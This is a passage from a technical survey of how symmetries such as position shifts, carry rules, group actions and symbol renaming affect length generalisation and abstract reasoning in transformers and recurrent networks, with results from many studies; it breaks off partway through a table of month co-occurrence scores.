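Offset symmetry gives no reason to expect success here, because it connects a delay of 20 in one part of the sequence to a delay of 20 in another, but not to a delay of 40, which belongs to a different orbit. The result also fits a remark in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) that rotary encoding in practice behaves like a lookup at a fixed distance and may impair length generalisation. Such a lookup works well for copying the token K places back, but not when the distance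 changes.

A network without any encoding can still work out positions from causal masking. The first token attends to one token, the second to two, and so on, so an even average over the available tokens differs from place to place. Later layers can use that difference. This takes capacity, however. Nevermann and Gros found that small networks without an encoding struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays. (Their main results also show the best of five runs, though they report only minor differences between runs.)

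The ranking of encodings can reverse. Cai and colleagues found that length generalisation transferred between tasks more strongly with rotary encoding than with no positional encoding. Nevermann and Gros, however, found that adding a second copying task mostly made rotary networks worse at unfamiliar delays. The two studies used different tasks and changed different things, so neither supports a general preference for one encoding.

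Matching content is a more direct way to avoid depending on distance. In an induction task, the network must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. One attention head can record the preceding token at each position. A second head can then search for a position whose record matches the current token, however far back it is. No rule based on position alone can find the target, so the measure of Han and colleagues is zero for every encoding. Their two-layer networks still generalised from 20 tokens to 60, with an accuracy of 0.84 for ALiBi, 0.43 for rotary encoding, 0.34 for no encoding, and 0.27 and 0.26 for the two absolute encodings.

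Offset symmetry is neither necessary nor sufficient for the search itself, which depends on matching tokens. It may still help with the first step, recording the previous token, because that token is always at the same offset. Han and colleagues suggest this is why absolute encodings did poorly.

Other tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, depend on every token between two positions. Mohri (2026) argues in *Rational Transductors* that rotary encoding does not help with these tasks, because it tracks the distance between two tokens regardless of what they are. Such tasks need a record that is updated after each token by the same rule.

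## Computations that repeat one step: carrying digits and tracking a state

Adding long numbers by hand repeats one step. At each place, one adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the remainder after dividing the sum by the base, and passes a new carry to the left. The carry is the record kept between steps. The rule is the same at every place, so anyone who knows it for one column can add numbers of any length.

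The rule is the same at every digit place, which is a shift symmetry. Each step also involves a group, addition modulo the base, but it is not obvious whether that group affects how far a trained network generalises.

### Three ways to carry in base 3

Dawes and colleagues studied this by changing the carry rule. School arithmetic carries 1 whenever two digits add up to the base or more, but other rules reproduce the integers equally well. Base 3 has three such rules, and under all of them adding 0 to a digit carries nothing.

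| | Standard rule | Rule that carries 2 | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Carry from 1 + 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Carry from 2 + 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The number 5 | 12 | 21 | 122 |
| The number 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Their sum, 7 | 21 | 12 | 121 |

The rule that carries 2 is standard addition with the digits 1 and 2 exchanged everywhere. The balanced rule goes beyond renaming by treating the digit 2 as −1, so 12 means 3 − 1 = 2, and 122 means 9 − 3 − 1 = 5. When these two numbers are added, the units give −1 − 1 = −2, which is 1 − 3, so one writes 1 and carries −1 (the digit 2). The threes place gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so one writes 2 and carries nothing. The nines place keeps its 1. The result is 121, or 9 − 3 + 1 = 7.

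A carry rule f must give the same result however one brackets a sum of three numbers. For two-digit numbers this means that

f(n,m) + f(n+m,p) = f(m,p) + f(n,m+p)

modulo the base, for all digits n, m and p. The left side is the total carry from (n + m) + p and the right side is the total carry from n + (m + p). With the digits 1, 1 and 2, the balanced rule gives 1 + 2 on the left, which is 0 modulo 3, and 0 + 0 on the right. Mathematicians call a function that meets this condition a cocycle, and *Combinatorics of balanced carries* (2013) describes ordinary carries in the same terms.

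For two-digit numbers in base b, Dawes and colleagues count b^(b−2) rules equivalent to ordinary addition, or 16 in base 4, 125 in base 5 and 100 million in base 10. Many of these rules fail on longer numbers. Under one base-4 rule, the sum of 001, 002 and 003 is 322 or 022, depending on which pair one adds first.

The rules that carry only one nonzero value work for numbers of any length. A few rules that carry several values also passed every test of associativity on numbers of up to five digits. Dawes and colleagues call these rules low-dimensional and leave open how far they extend. The base-3 rule among them extends to any length, because it is the addition rule of balanced ternary, a long-established number system.

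### What makes a carry rule hard to learn

They characterised each rule with three measures:

1. The fractal dimension describes how jagged the boundary between different carries is in a table of all pairs of k-digit numbers. If N cells lie on the boundary, the estimate is log N / log bᵏ. For the standard rule in base 3 with two digits, N is 8 and the estimate is log 8 / log 9, or about 0.95. It approaches 1 for longer numbers, because the boundary is a straight line.
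2. The frequency of carrying is the share of additions that produce a nonzero carry, averaged over the places.
3. The associativity fraction is the share of sampled triples for which both bracketings give the same sum.

They then trained separate networks on each of the 144 rules in bases 3 to 5, with ten random starts per rule. Each was a small recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates a hidden state with the same weights at every step, and it had only as many hidden units as the base. The network received the digits as one-hot vectors, column by column from the right, and had to output each digit of the sum. The training set contained all pairs of three-digit numbers, from 729 pairs in base 3 to 15,625 in base 5.

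With the single-value rules, the networks were nearly perfect on six-digit numbers and still highly accurate on ten-digit ones. Accuracy was lower with the low-dimensional rules and lowest with the remaining rules, and the gaps widened as the numbers got longer. Across the rules, the best six-digit accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the associativity fraction, −0.87 with the fractal dimension and −0.66 with the frequency of carrying.

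The first of these correlations mostly reflects a contrast between rules that encode the integers and rules that eventually fail to, because 125 of the 144 rules are in base 5 and many of those aren't associative. It therefore supports symmetry as an explanation less strongly than it appears to. The comparison between single-value and low-dimensional rules is more informative. Both kinds have an associativity fraction of exactly 1 at every length tested and repeat one step at every place, yet the networks learned the single-value rules better. The symmetry of addition can't explain this difference, because both kinds encode the same integers. So even if far extrapolation did require a known symmetry, as Dawes and colleagues claim, the symmetry would not predict how well a network extrapolates.

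Frequent carrying doesn't explain the difference either, because the low-dimensional rules carry less often. The balanced rule carries for two of the nine digit pairs in base 3 and the standard rule for three. *Carries, group theory, and additive combinatorics* (2013) proves that no choice of digits needs fewer carries than the balanced one. Dawes and colleagues found that, within these two classes, networks were more accurate on rules that carry more often, presumably because they got more practice at carrying.

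Fractal dimension is a doubtful explanation too, because it depends on the order in which the digits are listed. Dawes and colleagues took the lowest dimension over several orders, all starting with 0, and got a value above 1.25 for every rule that carries more than one nonzero value. But listing the digits of the balanced rule as −1, 0, 1 gives a boundary of two straight lines, with dimension 1, the same as for the standard rule. A network with one-hot inputs receives no digit order, so it is hard to see how a jagged boundary could have made the balanced rule harder for it.

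A simpler difference is the number of cases in a single step. Under the standard rule in base 3, the incoming carry is 0 or 1, so there are 18 combinations of two digits and a carry. Under the balanced rule, the carry can take three values, so there are 27 combinations, and the network has to distinguish the three carry values with three hidden units. No experiment has varied the number of cases separately, but having more cases would make the step harder to learn without changing the group.

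The encoding of the digits also affects learning. Every single-value rule is the standard rule with its digits renamed, so these rules are equally hard to learn with one-hot digits. Dawes and colleagues used codes that overlap for digits next to each other in a chosen order. In base 5, codes that followed the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 sped up learning of the rules that carry 1 or 4, while the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 helped with the rules that carry 2 or 3.

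### Lining up the columns

The column-by-column format made the task easier for these networks by pairing digits with the same place value. If all the digits of one number come before all the digits of the other, the network must find the pairs itself, which Dawes and colleagues describe as extremely difficult to learn. Transformers have the same difficulty. The matching digits are further apart in longer numbers, so a head that attends a fixed distance back will miss the matching digit when the length changes.

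An early remedy was to write each digit's place next to it as an extra symbol. Two methods from 2024, Abacus embeddings and position coupling, moved this information into the position code. They give digits with the same place value the same position index, whichever of the two numbers they belong to. Both also start the indexing at a random point during training, so that the network trains on higher indices too. In both methods, the designer supplies the symmetry between columns.

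### Shuffled cups

A carry is an example of a state that each step updates. In the general problem, a group acts on a set of states and each step applies one element of the group, so y₁ = g₁·y₀, y₂ = g₂·y₁ and so on.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 2. The first move swaps the cups in places 2 and 4, so the ball moves to place 4. The second shifts every cup one place to the right and brings the last cup to the front, so the ball moves to place 5. The third swaps the cups in places 1 and 5, so the ball ends up in place 1. At each step, the ball's new place depends only on its current place and the move.

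If the five cups can only rotate, as on a turntable, exactly one of the five rotations takes the ball from place 2 to place 4, and tracking the ball is addition modulo 5. If every rearrangement is allowed, 24 of the 120 take the ball from place 2 to place 4, because the other four cups can go anywhere. An action is simply transitive if, for any two states, exactly one group element takes the first to the second, as is true of the rotations.

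The same group can also act simply transitively. If the five cups have different colours and the state is the whole arrangement, exactly one of the 120 rearrangements turns a given arrangement into another.

### How far a chain of thought extends

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that this property of the action determines how far a transformer extends what it has learned. In a chain of thought, a model writes intermediate results before its final answer. Here the input lists the moves as clauses such as "x₂ = g₂(x₁)", then gives the value of x₀. The model writes the values of x₁, x₂ and so on in turn.

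To write each new value, the model needs the latest value and the move that applies to it. Their transformer has one layer and no positional encoding, so its attention has to find the right move by matching the variable's name. When the researchers shuffled the clauses in a trained model's input, attention still went to the right clauses.

In the proof, the layer after attention first learns to apply a single move, using chains of length 1. Attention then learns to retrieve the right clauses, using chains of length 2. If the action is simply transitive, the model trained only on these short chains is almost always right on chains of length up to about dᶜ, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

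As in the copying task, dilution limits how long a chain the model can follow. At the last step of a 160-move chain, there are 318 irrelevant clauses and only two relevant ones. Huang and colleagues proved that training on a simply transitive action makes the weights on irrelevant clauses small enough for the model to follow long chains.

For the full permutation group, their guarantee covers only chains up to twice the training length. They attribute the difference to distractors, which are clauses containing a different move that also takes the current state to the correct next state. A model that attends to a distractor still gives the right answer, so training can reach a low loss before attention is concentrated on the right clause. This less concentrated attention fails on longer chains.

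This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With random moves, the chance that another clause would also produce the right next state is one divided by the number of states for both types of action, or 1 in 5 for rearrangements of five cups and 1 in 6 for a turntable with six places. On the turntable such a clause contains the same move, while with free rearrangement it usually contains a different one, so the network may learn to treat whole families of moves alike. Since such clauses are about equally common in both cases, the difference must come from effects like this. The theorem for permutations guarantees a doubling but, as stated, does not rule out a longer reach.

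Huang and colleagues found a large gap between rotations and rearrangements. They trained models on chains of five moves, using either rotations of six places or all rearrangements of five, and made the models build on their own earlier answers in the test. With rotations, accuracy was nearly perfect even at 160 moves. To get a whole chain of that length right 95 per cent of the time, a model must get about 99.97 per cent of individual steps right. With rearrangements, accuracy held up only to a modest multiple of the training length.

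However, the comparison changes more than the type of action. There are 6 rotations and 120 rearrangements, and the order of moves matters only for the rearrangements. A cleaner test would use the 120 rearrangements twice, once to track a single ball and once to track the whole arrangement.

The measurements of attention are also mixed. As the theory predicts, on longer chains attention to the right move weakened at later steps for rearrangements but stayed fairly even for rotations. Attention to the latest value, however, was more stable for rearrangements than for rotations. Huang and colleagues conjecture that attention to the moves matters more.

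The researchers then used self-training to extend the rearrangement model to longer problems. The model trained on five moves wrote out solutions to ten-move problems and was then trained on those solutions as if they were correct. The researchers repeated this at 20 and 40 moves. The method works as long as the model is already reliable at twice its current training length, because then nearly all the solutions it produces are right. After three doublings, the model matched the rotation model's accuracy up to 160 moves. The group and its action were the same throughout, so neither can have set a fixed limit on length. In the theory, enough doublings let the model handle the longest chain the vocabulary allows.

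### Why five cups are harder than four

Rearrangements of five or more objects are also hard because of a limit on what a network can compute at all. A transformer that must answer immediately, without writing intermediate results, runs the same number of layers however long the input is. That is enough in principle for rotations. Their order doesn't matter, so the network can count how often each one occurs and combine the counts.

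Even when order matters, one can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 128 moves and 10 for 1,024, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a number of rounds that grows logarithmically. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that one can recast every problem in NC¹ in this form. A method that tracked five objects in a fixed number of rounds could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC¹ in a fixed number of rounds. The proof does not cover four or fewer objects, because their rearrangements break down into layers of simpler groups in which order doesn't matter.

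Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The formal conjecture is that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds when their gates can count. Transformers of fixed depth can't solve problems outside TC⁰. *The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) still assumes this conjecture when it concludes that they can't track five objects at every length.

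The limit applies to all lengths taken together, since a large enough network can handle any one length. It disappears when the model writes out its steps, because each step adds another pass through the layers. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on five objects is an example.

Transformers can also fail to generalise on tasks that are well within what they can compute. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking tasks into four levels, from variables that never change to arbitrary updates. It proves that the class of problems on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs excludes some tasks even at the second level, where a program can overwrite its variables. Overwriting a value can't be undone, so these updates don't form a group, and the difficulty doesn't come from group structure.

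### One group, several outcomes

A fixed-depth network can compute addition modulo m, but learning it over sequences of different lengths can take an enormous amount of data. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest training set with which a network learned to sum at most L numbers modulo m. The test sequences were no longer than those in training.

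For m = 5 and L = 20, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the running totals after reading the whole sequence, but 2 million if it had to output each total as soon as it read the corresponding number. Recurrent networks did better with the second format. In the first, they had to recall the whole sequence to write out the totals, and they did not generalise to longer sequences.

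Transformers mostly learned a separate solution for each length. Training them on one length did little to improve their performance on others and sometimes reduced it, whereas recurrent networks applied what they had learned at one length to the rest. The more a model shared between lengths, the better it generalised to sequences longer than any in training. The group was the same for both types of network, but they differed in whether training led to one reusable step.

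A recurrent network has to reuse the same step because it applies the same weights each time. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested how much this helps in transformers. In each problem, five people held balls of different colours and swapped them in pairs, and the network had to report who held which colour at the end without writing intermediate results. They compared a recurrent transformer, which applied the same block of layers once per swap, with an ordinary transformer, which had a fixed number of different layers. Training used problems with 2 to 10 swaps, and an answer counted as correct only if all five colours were right.

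| Network | Form of each swap | Position code | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 1 layer | One symbol | None | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Recurrent, 1 layer | One symbol | Absolute | 18.0% | 0% |
| Recurrent, 1 layer | Sentence | Absolute | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary, 7 layers | One symbol | None | 28.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, 4 layers, wider | One symbol | None | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers, wider | One symbol | None | 38.1% | 0% |

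The first four networks were all perfect on new problems with 2 to 10 swaps. The group and its action are the same in every row, but accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps ranges from almost zero to almost perfect. Reusing the same layers helped considerably. The one-layer recurrent network did much better than the seven-layer ordinary one, although the two used similar amounts of computation in training. But reuse was not enough when absolute positions tied the computation to places seen in training, or when each swap was a sentence such as "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls", which the network had to interpret before it could apply the swap.

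Even the best recurrent networks scored close to chance at 40 to 80 swaps. A network that had learned to perform one swap exactly, and did so once per repetition, would have been right at every length. Running the block more than once per swap let the networks handle somewhat longer sequences. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gradually refines its answer to the whole problem instead of carrying out one swap at a time.

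## Changing the names of symbols

The solution to a problem about people swapping balls doesn't depend on their names. If "Entity 0" becomes "Maria" throughout, the same person ends up with the same ball. When researchers ask whether a network reasons abstractly, they often mean whether its answers have this symmetry.

The induction task is the simplest example. After "a b … a", the answer is b, because b followed the previous a. If we rename a as u and b as v, the sequence becomes "u v … u" and the answer becomes v, so the rule is equivariant under renaming.

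### Which renamings a task allows

Some tasks do depend on names. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) call a renaming admissible if it preserves the fixed relations between tokens that the task relies on. If R is the set of related token tuples, such as pairs of a country and its capital, a permutation π of the vocabulary is admissible if every tuple w is in R exactly when π(w) is. The admissible permutations form a group.

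The copying rule doesn't depend on any fixed relations between symbols, so every permutation is admissible. The rule continues "Paris 7 … Paris" with 7, and if Paris and Rome are exchanged, it still continues "Rome 7 … Rome" with 7. But the same exchange turns the true pair (France, Paris) into the false pair (France, Rome), which makes the answer to "What is the capital of France?" wrong. Exchanging France and Italy as well would make the pairs true again. With three countries and their capitals, only 6 of the 720 permutations of the six names preserve every pair, and even those may give wrong answers to questions about rivers.

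One can list the admissible renamings for the copying rule without knowing any answers, but listing them for capitals requires knowing the facts first, so the symmetry can't explain how a network gets an unfamiliar fact right. Real text mixes the two kinds of task. In one of Musat and colleagues' examples, "Turing" often follows "Alan" in books on computer science, but some documents are about Alan Baker, and in those a model does better by copying from the context.

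### What the symmetry does to training

Suppose an admissible renaming swaps two tokens. If the swap leaves the weights unchanged, it also leaves the gradient averaged over all the data unchanged, so the weights keep this symmetry after the next training step. Musat and colleagues used this argument, and a similar one for shifts of position, to prove that once the weights are in a certain small set, training keeps them there.

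The weights in this set combine a few elementary operations, such as matching a token with itself, matching it with its usual partner, and attending to the previous position. For a transformer with two single-head attention layers, the set has only 28 dimensions. The proof assumes fixed token vectors at right angles to one another and a gradient averaged over the whole data distribution. Ordinary random starting weights lie outside the set. Musat and colleagues observed training move towards it in their experiments, but acknowledge that they have not proved that this happens.

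The symmetry also allows competing solutions. In the two-layer network, learning concentrated on four directions. Three of them together build the copying mechanism, and the fourth lets the network recall which token usually follows another, such as "Turing" after "Alan". Training confined to these four directions followed nearly the same course as unrestricted training.

The network memorised the usual partners first, which slowed its learning of copying. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and v the share of the other questions in which the usual partner is wrong. Once the network has memorised the partners, the gradient for copying falls to about r + (1 − r)v of its earlier size. If both shares are 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent. Repeating the relevant pair in the context strengthens the gradient. The data therefore strongly influence which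 of the permitted solutions develops, and when.

If a task has no fixed relations, the restriction is tighter. An attention head that compares tokens in two places can in principle have a separate score for every pair of tokens, which is a million scores for a vocabulary of 1,000. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the starting weights treat all tokens alike, idealised training leaves only two scores, one for equal tokens and one for unequal tokens. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax output, so each comparison only tests whether the tokens are equal, and the difference between the two scores sets the strength of the test.

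When Tomàs and colleagues trained RFM without the diagonal of the addition table, its features collapsed in the same way. This made RFM fail at addition, but a network can copy by detecting only whether symbols are equal.

D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the theorem still doesn't determine which places the head compares or how much weight it gives each one. Suppose a text ends in "a b" and earlier contained "a b x" and "c b y". If each matching token adds 1 to the score, the head divides its attention between x and y in the ratio 73 to 27. If each match adds 2, the ratio is 88 to 12. Both heads are symmetric under renaming, but they make different predictions. In the experiments, trained networks gave weight to partial matches like "c b". They weighted a match on the latest token more heavily when the data made that token more informative than the one before it.

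### Symbols that never occurred in training

A stricter test uses symbols that were absent from training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) makes this test precise with template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders, and different placeholders stand for different symbols. In the simplest task, strings of the form αα are labelled +1 and those of the form αβ are labelled −1. For example, a network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, and then have to label CC and CD.

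Fully connected networks fail this test however many examples they train on. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved this using the same kind of equivariance that makes these networks treat all renamed addition tables alike. A fully connected network has separate weights for C in the first place and C in the second, so training is equivariant even when only the symbols in the second place are renamed. Swapping C and D there turns CC into CD but doesn't change the training set, which contains neither symbol. The network's output, averaged over the random starting weights, must therefore be the same for both strings, although their labels are opposite.

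A transformer gives a symbol the same vector wherever it stands, so this argument applies only to renamings of both places at once, and none of those turns CC into CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide one-layer transformer can solve any template task with numerical labels, as long as no string fits two templates. With high probability, its error on new symbols is at most a constant times

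√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. For the task with αα and αβ, ρ is m/2 if the training examples use m symbols equally often. More examples of the same few symbols are therefore not enough for the guarantee.

The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained, so the transformer behaves as a kernel method with a fixed kernel. Such methods can't learn modular addition from a small share of the table, but here the kernel already depends on which positions hold equal symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also gave each attention head one extra trainable number that makes equal tokens easier to match. In their experiments, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten.

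Symbol diversity matters even though the rule ignores names. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) attributes this to accidental overlaps between training examples. For the templates αβα and αββ, two random examples share at least one symbol 19 per cent of the time with 20 symbols, but only 2 per cent with 200. A shared symbol makes the kernel rate two examples as more similar for a reason unrelated to their templates. If A happened to occur mostly in examples labelled +1, the model could learn to associate A itself with +1.

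Their theorem compares the trained classifier with an ideal one that is given only templates. A string of new symbols is sure to get the right label if the ideal classifier's lead is larger than the error caused by overlaps. That error depends on how the overlaps are spread across examples and whether some cancel each other, so it can differ between two training sets that use their symbols equally often and have equally many overlaps. The theory covers models with fixed features and a fixed list of labels, so it leaves out tasks in which the answer is itself a new symbol.

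### Writing a new symbol

Such tasks are harder, because a network that recognises a pattern of new symbols may still be unable to output a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with long token vectors fail on new symbols even when the task is only to repeat the input. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found a further obstacle when several symbols are new at once.

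Ten-layer transformers were trained on logic problems with rules such as "If A then B", and wrote out each deduction before answering. The test used 100 variable names that were in the vocabulary but never occurred in training. All the networks did well with familiar names, but a standard transformer failed when even one name was new, because training had taught it never to output that token. It skipped the new name or wrote a familiar one instead.

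The researchers then added attention heads that pass a token's own vector directly to the output, which makes copying easier. Trained on 9,600 different names, this network handled one new name but still failed when every name was new.

The reason lies partly in the token vectors, which these networks use both to read a token and to write it. During training, the vectors of the unseen tokens became almost identical, so the network could hardly tell one new name from another. Lazić and colleagues proved that for ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

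1 − η(λ − r²p),

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay, r limits the size of the network's final internal vector, and p is the highest probability it gives to either token on the training examples. Once p is close to zero, the distance shrinks at every step. The vectors also became much more alike in a run without weight decay, so decay is not the only cause.

Freezing all the token vectors at their random starting values let the networks solve problems in which every name was new. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked, provided the network had enough names in training or the extra copying heads. These interventions restore a symmetry that training otherwise destroys. Once the vectors are trained, the network treats new and familiar tokens differently, even though the logic of the problem is the same for both. Freezing the vectors prevents this because a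 new token's vector then comes from the same random distribution as the familiar ones.

The effect also appears in released language models. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens set aside for later use. In the smallest model, the average similarity between their vectors was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for tokens in ordinary use. In the largest, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with the unused tokens as names, but fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. The similar vectors may explain the difference, although the model had also seen the adjectives and letters in its earlier training.

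### Letters that change meaning in every sequence

Renaming can also give familiar tokens new meanings. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "kb = i", where the letters stand for elements of a group and i is the product of k and b. The groups were addition modulo each number from 3 to 10 and the symmetries of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. For each sequence, they assigned 16 tokens to group elements at random, so k might mean 2 in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next.

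Storing a meaning for k therefore could not help the network. Given enough facts, the network was still almost perfect on products that the sequence had not shown in either order, and on eight-element groups that were absent from training.

When each symbol always stands for the same number, networks add modulo p by turning numbers into angles. Todd and colleagues found different mechanisms when the names change, including elimination. Suppose k, m and t stand for 0, 1 and 2 modulo 3, and the sequence contains "mm = t" and "mk = m". To complete "mt =", the network can start with all three letters as candidates. In a group, combining m with different elements gives different results, so t and m are already taken and the answer must be k. This is correct, since 1 + 2 leaves remainder 0, and elimination works without identifying which number each letter stands for.

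The network also copied facts it had already seen, copied the answer to "ck" when asked for "kc", and recognised the identity element. Addition has the same opposing shifts whether or not the names are fixed, so this symmetry alone can't determine which mechanism a network learns. The network learned a different mechanism here because the constant renaming ruled out any solution that depends on fixed meanings.

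Associativity played a smaller part than Hwang and Park's account would suggest. Accuracy was only about 60 per cent on sequences designed so that associativity could supply the answer, compared with at least 92 per cent on those designed for each of the other mechanisms. The ability to use associativity was also the last to improve in training. These results show that a network can generalise well to unseen products without reliably using associativity to derive them. They don't refute Hwang and Park, because correct answers satisfy the associative law however the network finds them.

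One attention head had a symmetry that some of the tasks lacked. For "kc", it copied the answer to "ck". It also favoured the copied answer in groups where the order of the symbols matters, even when that answer was wrong.

Accuracy fell when Todd and colleagues tested structures other than groups. It was good for tables that obey only associativity and worse for Latin squares. It collapsed for tables that obey no laws, whose missing products no learner could infer.

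### Shift ciphers as a behavioural test

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. CAT becomes FDW at shift 3, OMF at shift 12 and PNG at shift 13. The 26 shifts act on the alphabet like addition modulo 26, so they form a small group of renamings for testing a language model.

If we move every letter of a coded message j places further and add j to the shift stated in the question, the original message stays the same. A decoder that respected this symmetry would be equally accurate at every shift. McCoy and colleagues reported in 2024 that earlier language models were instead more accurate at shifts that are more common in text. Shift 13 is especially common because people on internet forums have long used it to hide spoilers.

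However, shift 13 also undoes itself, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right message. Comparing only the other shifts avoids this problem. Changing the shift also changes how a coded message splits into tokens, so unequal accuracy shows that the model as a whole lacks the symmetry but doesn't identify the cause.

Lazić and colleagues cite this work and a follow-up on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as evidence that accuracy depends heavily on how likely the task, the input or the output is in the training data. Both papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how strong the effect is in current reasoning models.

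### Averaging answers over rewritings

A finished model that lacks a symmetry can still be given it from outside. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, put the same problem to a model in several equivalent forms and average its answers. Let F(g) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers when it reads the rewriting g. The averaged scores are

q = (1/|G|) Σ F(g),

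where the sum runs over all |G| rewritings in the group G, and the answer with the highest score wins. Like any average over a whole group, q is exactly invariant.

The full average is usually impractical to compute, because even a graph with 20 points has about two billion billion numberings. A random sample whose size grows with the logarithm of |G| is enough for a good approximation, as in Tahmasebi and Weber's earlier theorem. When they measured models' answer probabilities on graph problems, the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of rewritings, so 16 rewritings removed about three quarters of the variation. Repeating the original question can't replace rewriting it, because repetition doesn't show how the model responds to the other forms.

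They tested this on open-weight models that reasoned step by step. For graphs, they renumbered the points and reordered the list of edges, so the gains don't come from renaming alone. For the question about height, they reordered the statements and swapped "taller than" and "shorter than". The table compares a single answer with votes over 16 answers.

| Task | Model | One answer | 16 answers to the original | 16 rewritings, one answer each |
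|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the edges, 24 points | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 81% | 92% |
| Count the edges, 16 points | Phi-4-mini | 71% | 89% | 99% |
| Count one point's edges, 16 points | Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Count one point's edges, 24 points | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| Find the tallest of 11 people | Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 79% | 99% |

Rewriting did significantly better than repeated answers to the original in 24 of 98 combinations of model, graph task and graph size, and significantly worse in 3. In most of the others, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

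In the first row, Qwen2.5-7B was right on all 16 rewritings for only 6 per cent of the graphs, and a single random rewriting gave the right count 38 per cent of the time. The vote was still right for 92 per cent. The wrong counts must have been scattered over many numbers, so the right count could win without a majority.

If rewriting a question changes its answer, one must undo that change before voting. On a multiple-choice science test, Tahmasebi and Weber reordered the four options and translated each chosen letter back to the original order. The vote was then right 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 24.4 per cent without the translation, which is about the same as guessing.

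Averaging fails when the model makes the same mistake on most rewritings. When asked whether a graph with eight points contains a cycle, every model tended to answer yes even when there was none. On graphs without a cycle, models answered yes to 48 per cent of the original questions and 62 per cent of the rewritings. Voting was less accurate than a single answer. If each of 15 independent votes has a 62 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 83 per cent of the time.

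## Symmetry in the statistics of text

Shifting every month name in a text by the same number of months nearly preserves the text's statistics, while most other renamings of the months would garble the text. For example, if every "January" becomes "February", every "February" becomes "March" and so on, with "December" becoming "January", months that were four apart are still four apart. If the chance of finding two months near each other depends only on the interval between them, allowing for how common each name is, the renamed text has the same pattern of co-occurrence as the original. This symmetry is a property of the data and exists whether or not a network is trained on it.

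Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (February 2026) that Wikipedia's text has this symmetry to a good approximation. They also proved that the symmetry makes a simple language model arrange its representations of the months in a circle.

### From a table of months to a circle

They score each pair of words i and j by

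M = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often. Real scores lie between −2 and 2. The table below uses invented whole numbers that depend only on the interval.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
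|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Feb** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mar** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Apr** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **May** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| **Jun** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
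| **Jul** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **Aug** | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
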